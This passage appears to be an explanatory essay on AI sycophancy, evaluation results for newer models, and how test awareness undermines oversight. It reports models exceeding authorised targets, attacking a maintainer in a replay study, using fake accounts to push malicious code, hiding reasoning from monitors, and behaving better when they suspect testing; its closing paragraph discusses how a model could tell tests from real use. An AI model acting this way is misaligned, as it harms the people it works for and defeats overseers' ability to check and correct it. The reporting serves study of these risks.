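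Training a model not to give way to users who are wrong may also make it resist users who are right, a risk that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) names in its title. A paper in *Nature* in April 2026, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites, reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Many of GPT-4o's users wanted its warmth above all, so a company that supplies more warmth has to work harder to keep its model honest.

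Newer models have done much better on tests of whether they stay within their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included results from a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. In the replay by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked the maintainer.

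But Opus 5.5's reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be under test, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain its restraint. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness accounts for the improvement in newer models. The same doubt applies to Astra. The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its own tests less informative as a result. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra breaks restrictions less often overall but could hide its reasoning from monitors when testers told it to.

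Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2012 that checking a sample of answers works only if the oracle cannot tell which answers people will check. A developer might disguise tests as ordinary use, or make ordinary use look like a test so that the model always behaves as if it is being watched. Either disguise would be hard to maintain if the model reads real people's mail all day and can compare it with the testers' made-up examples.
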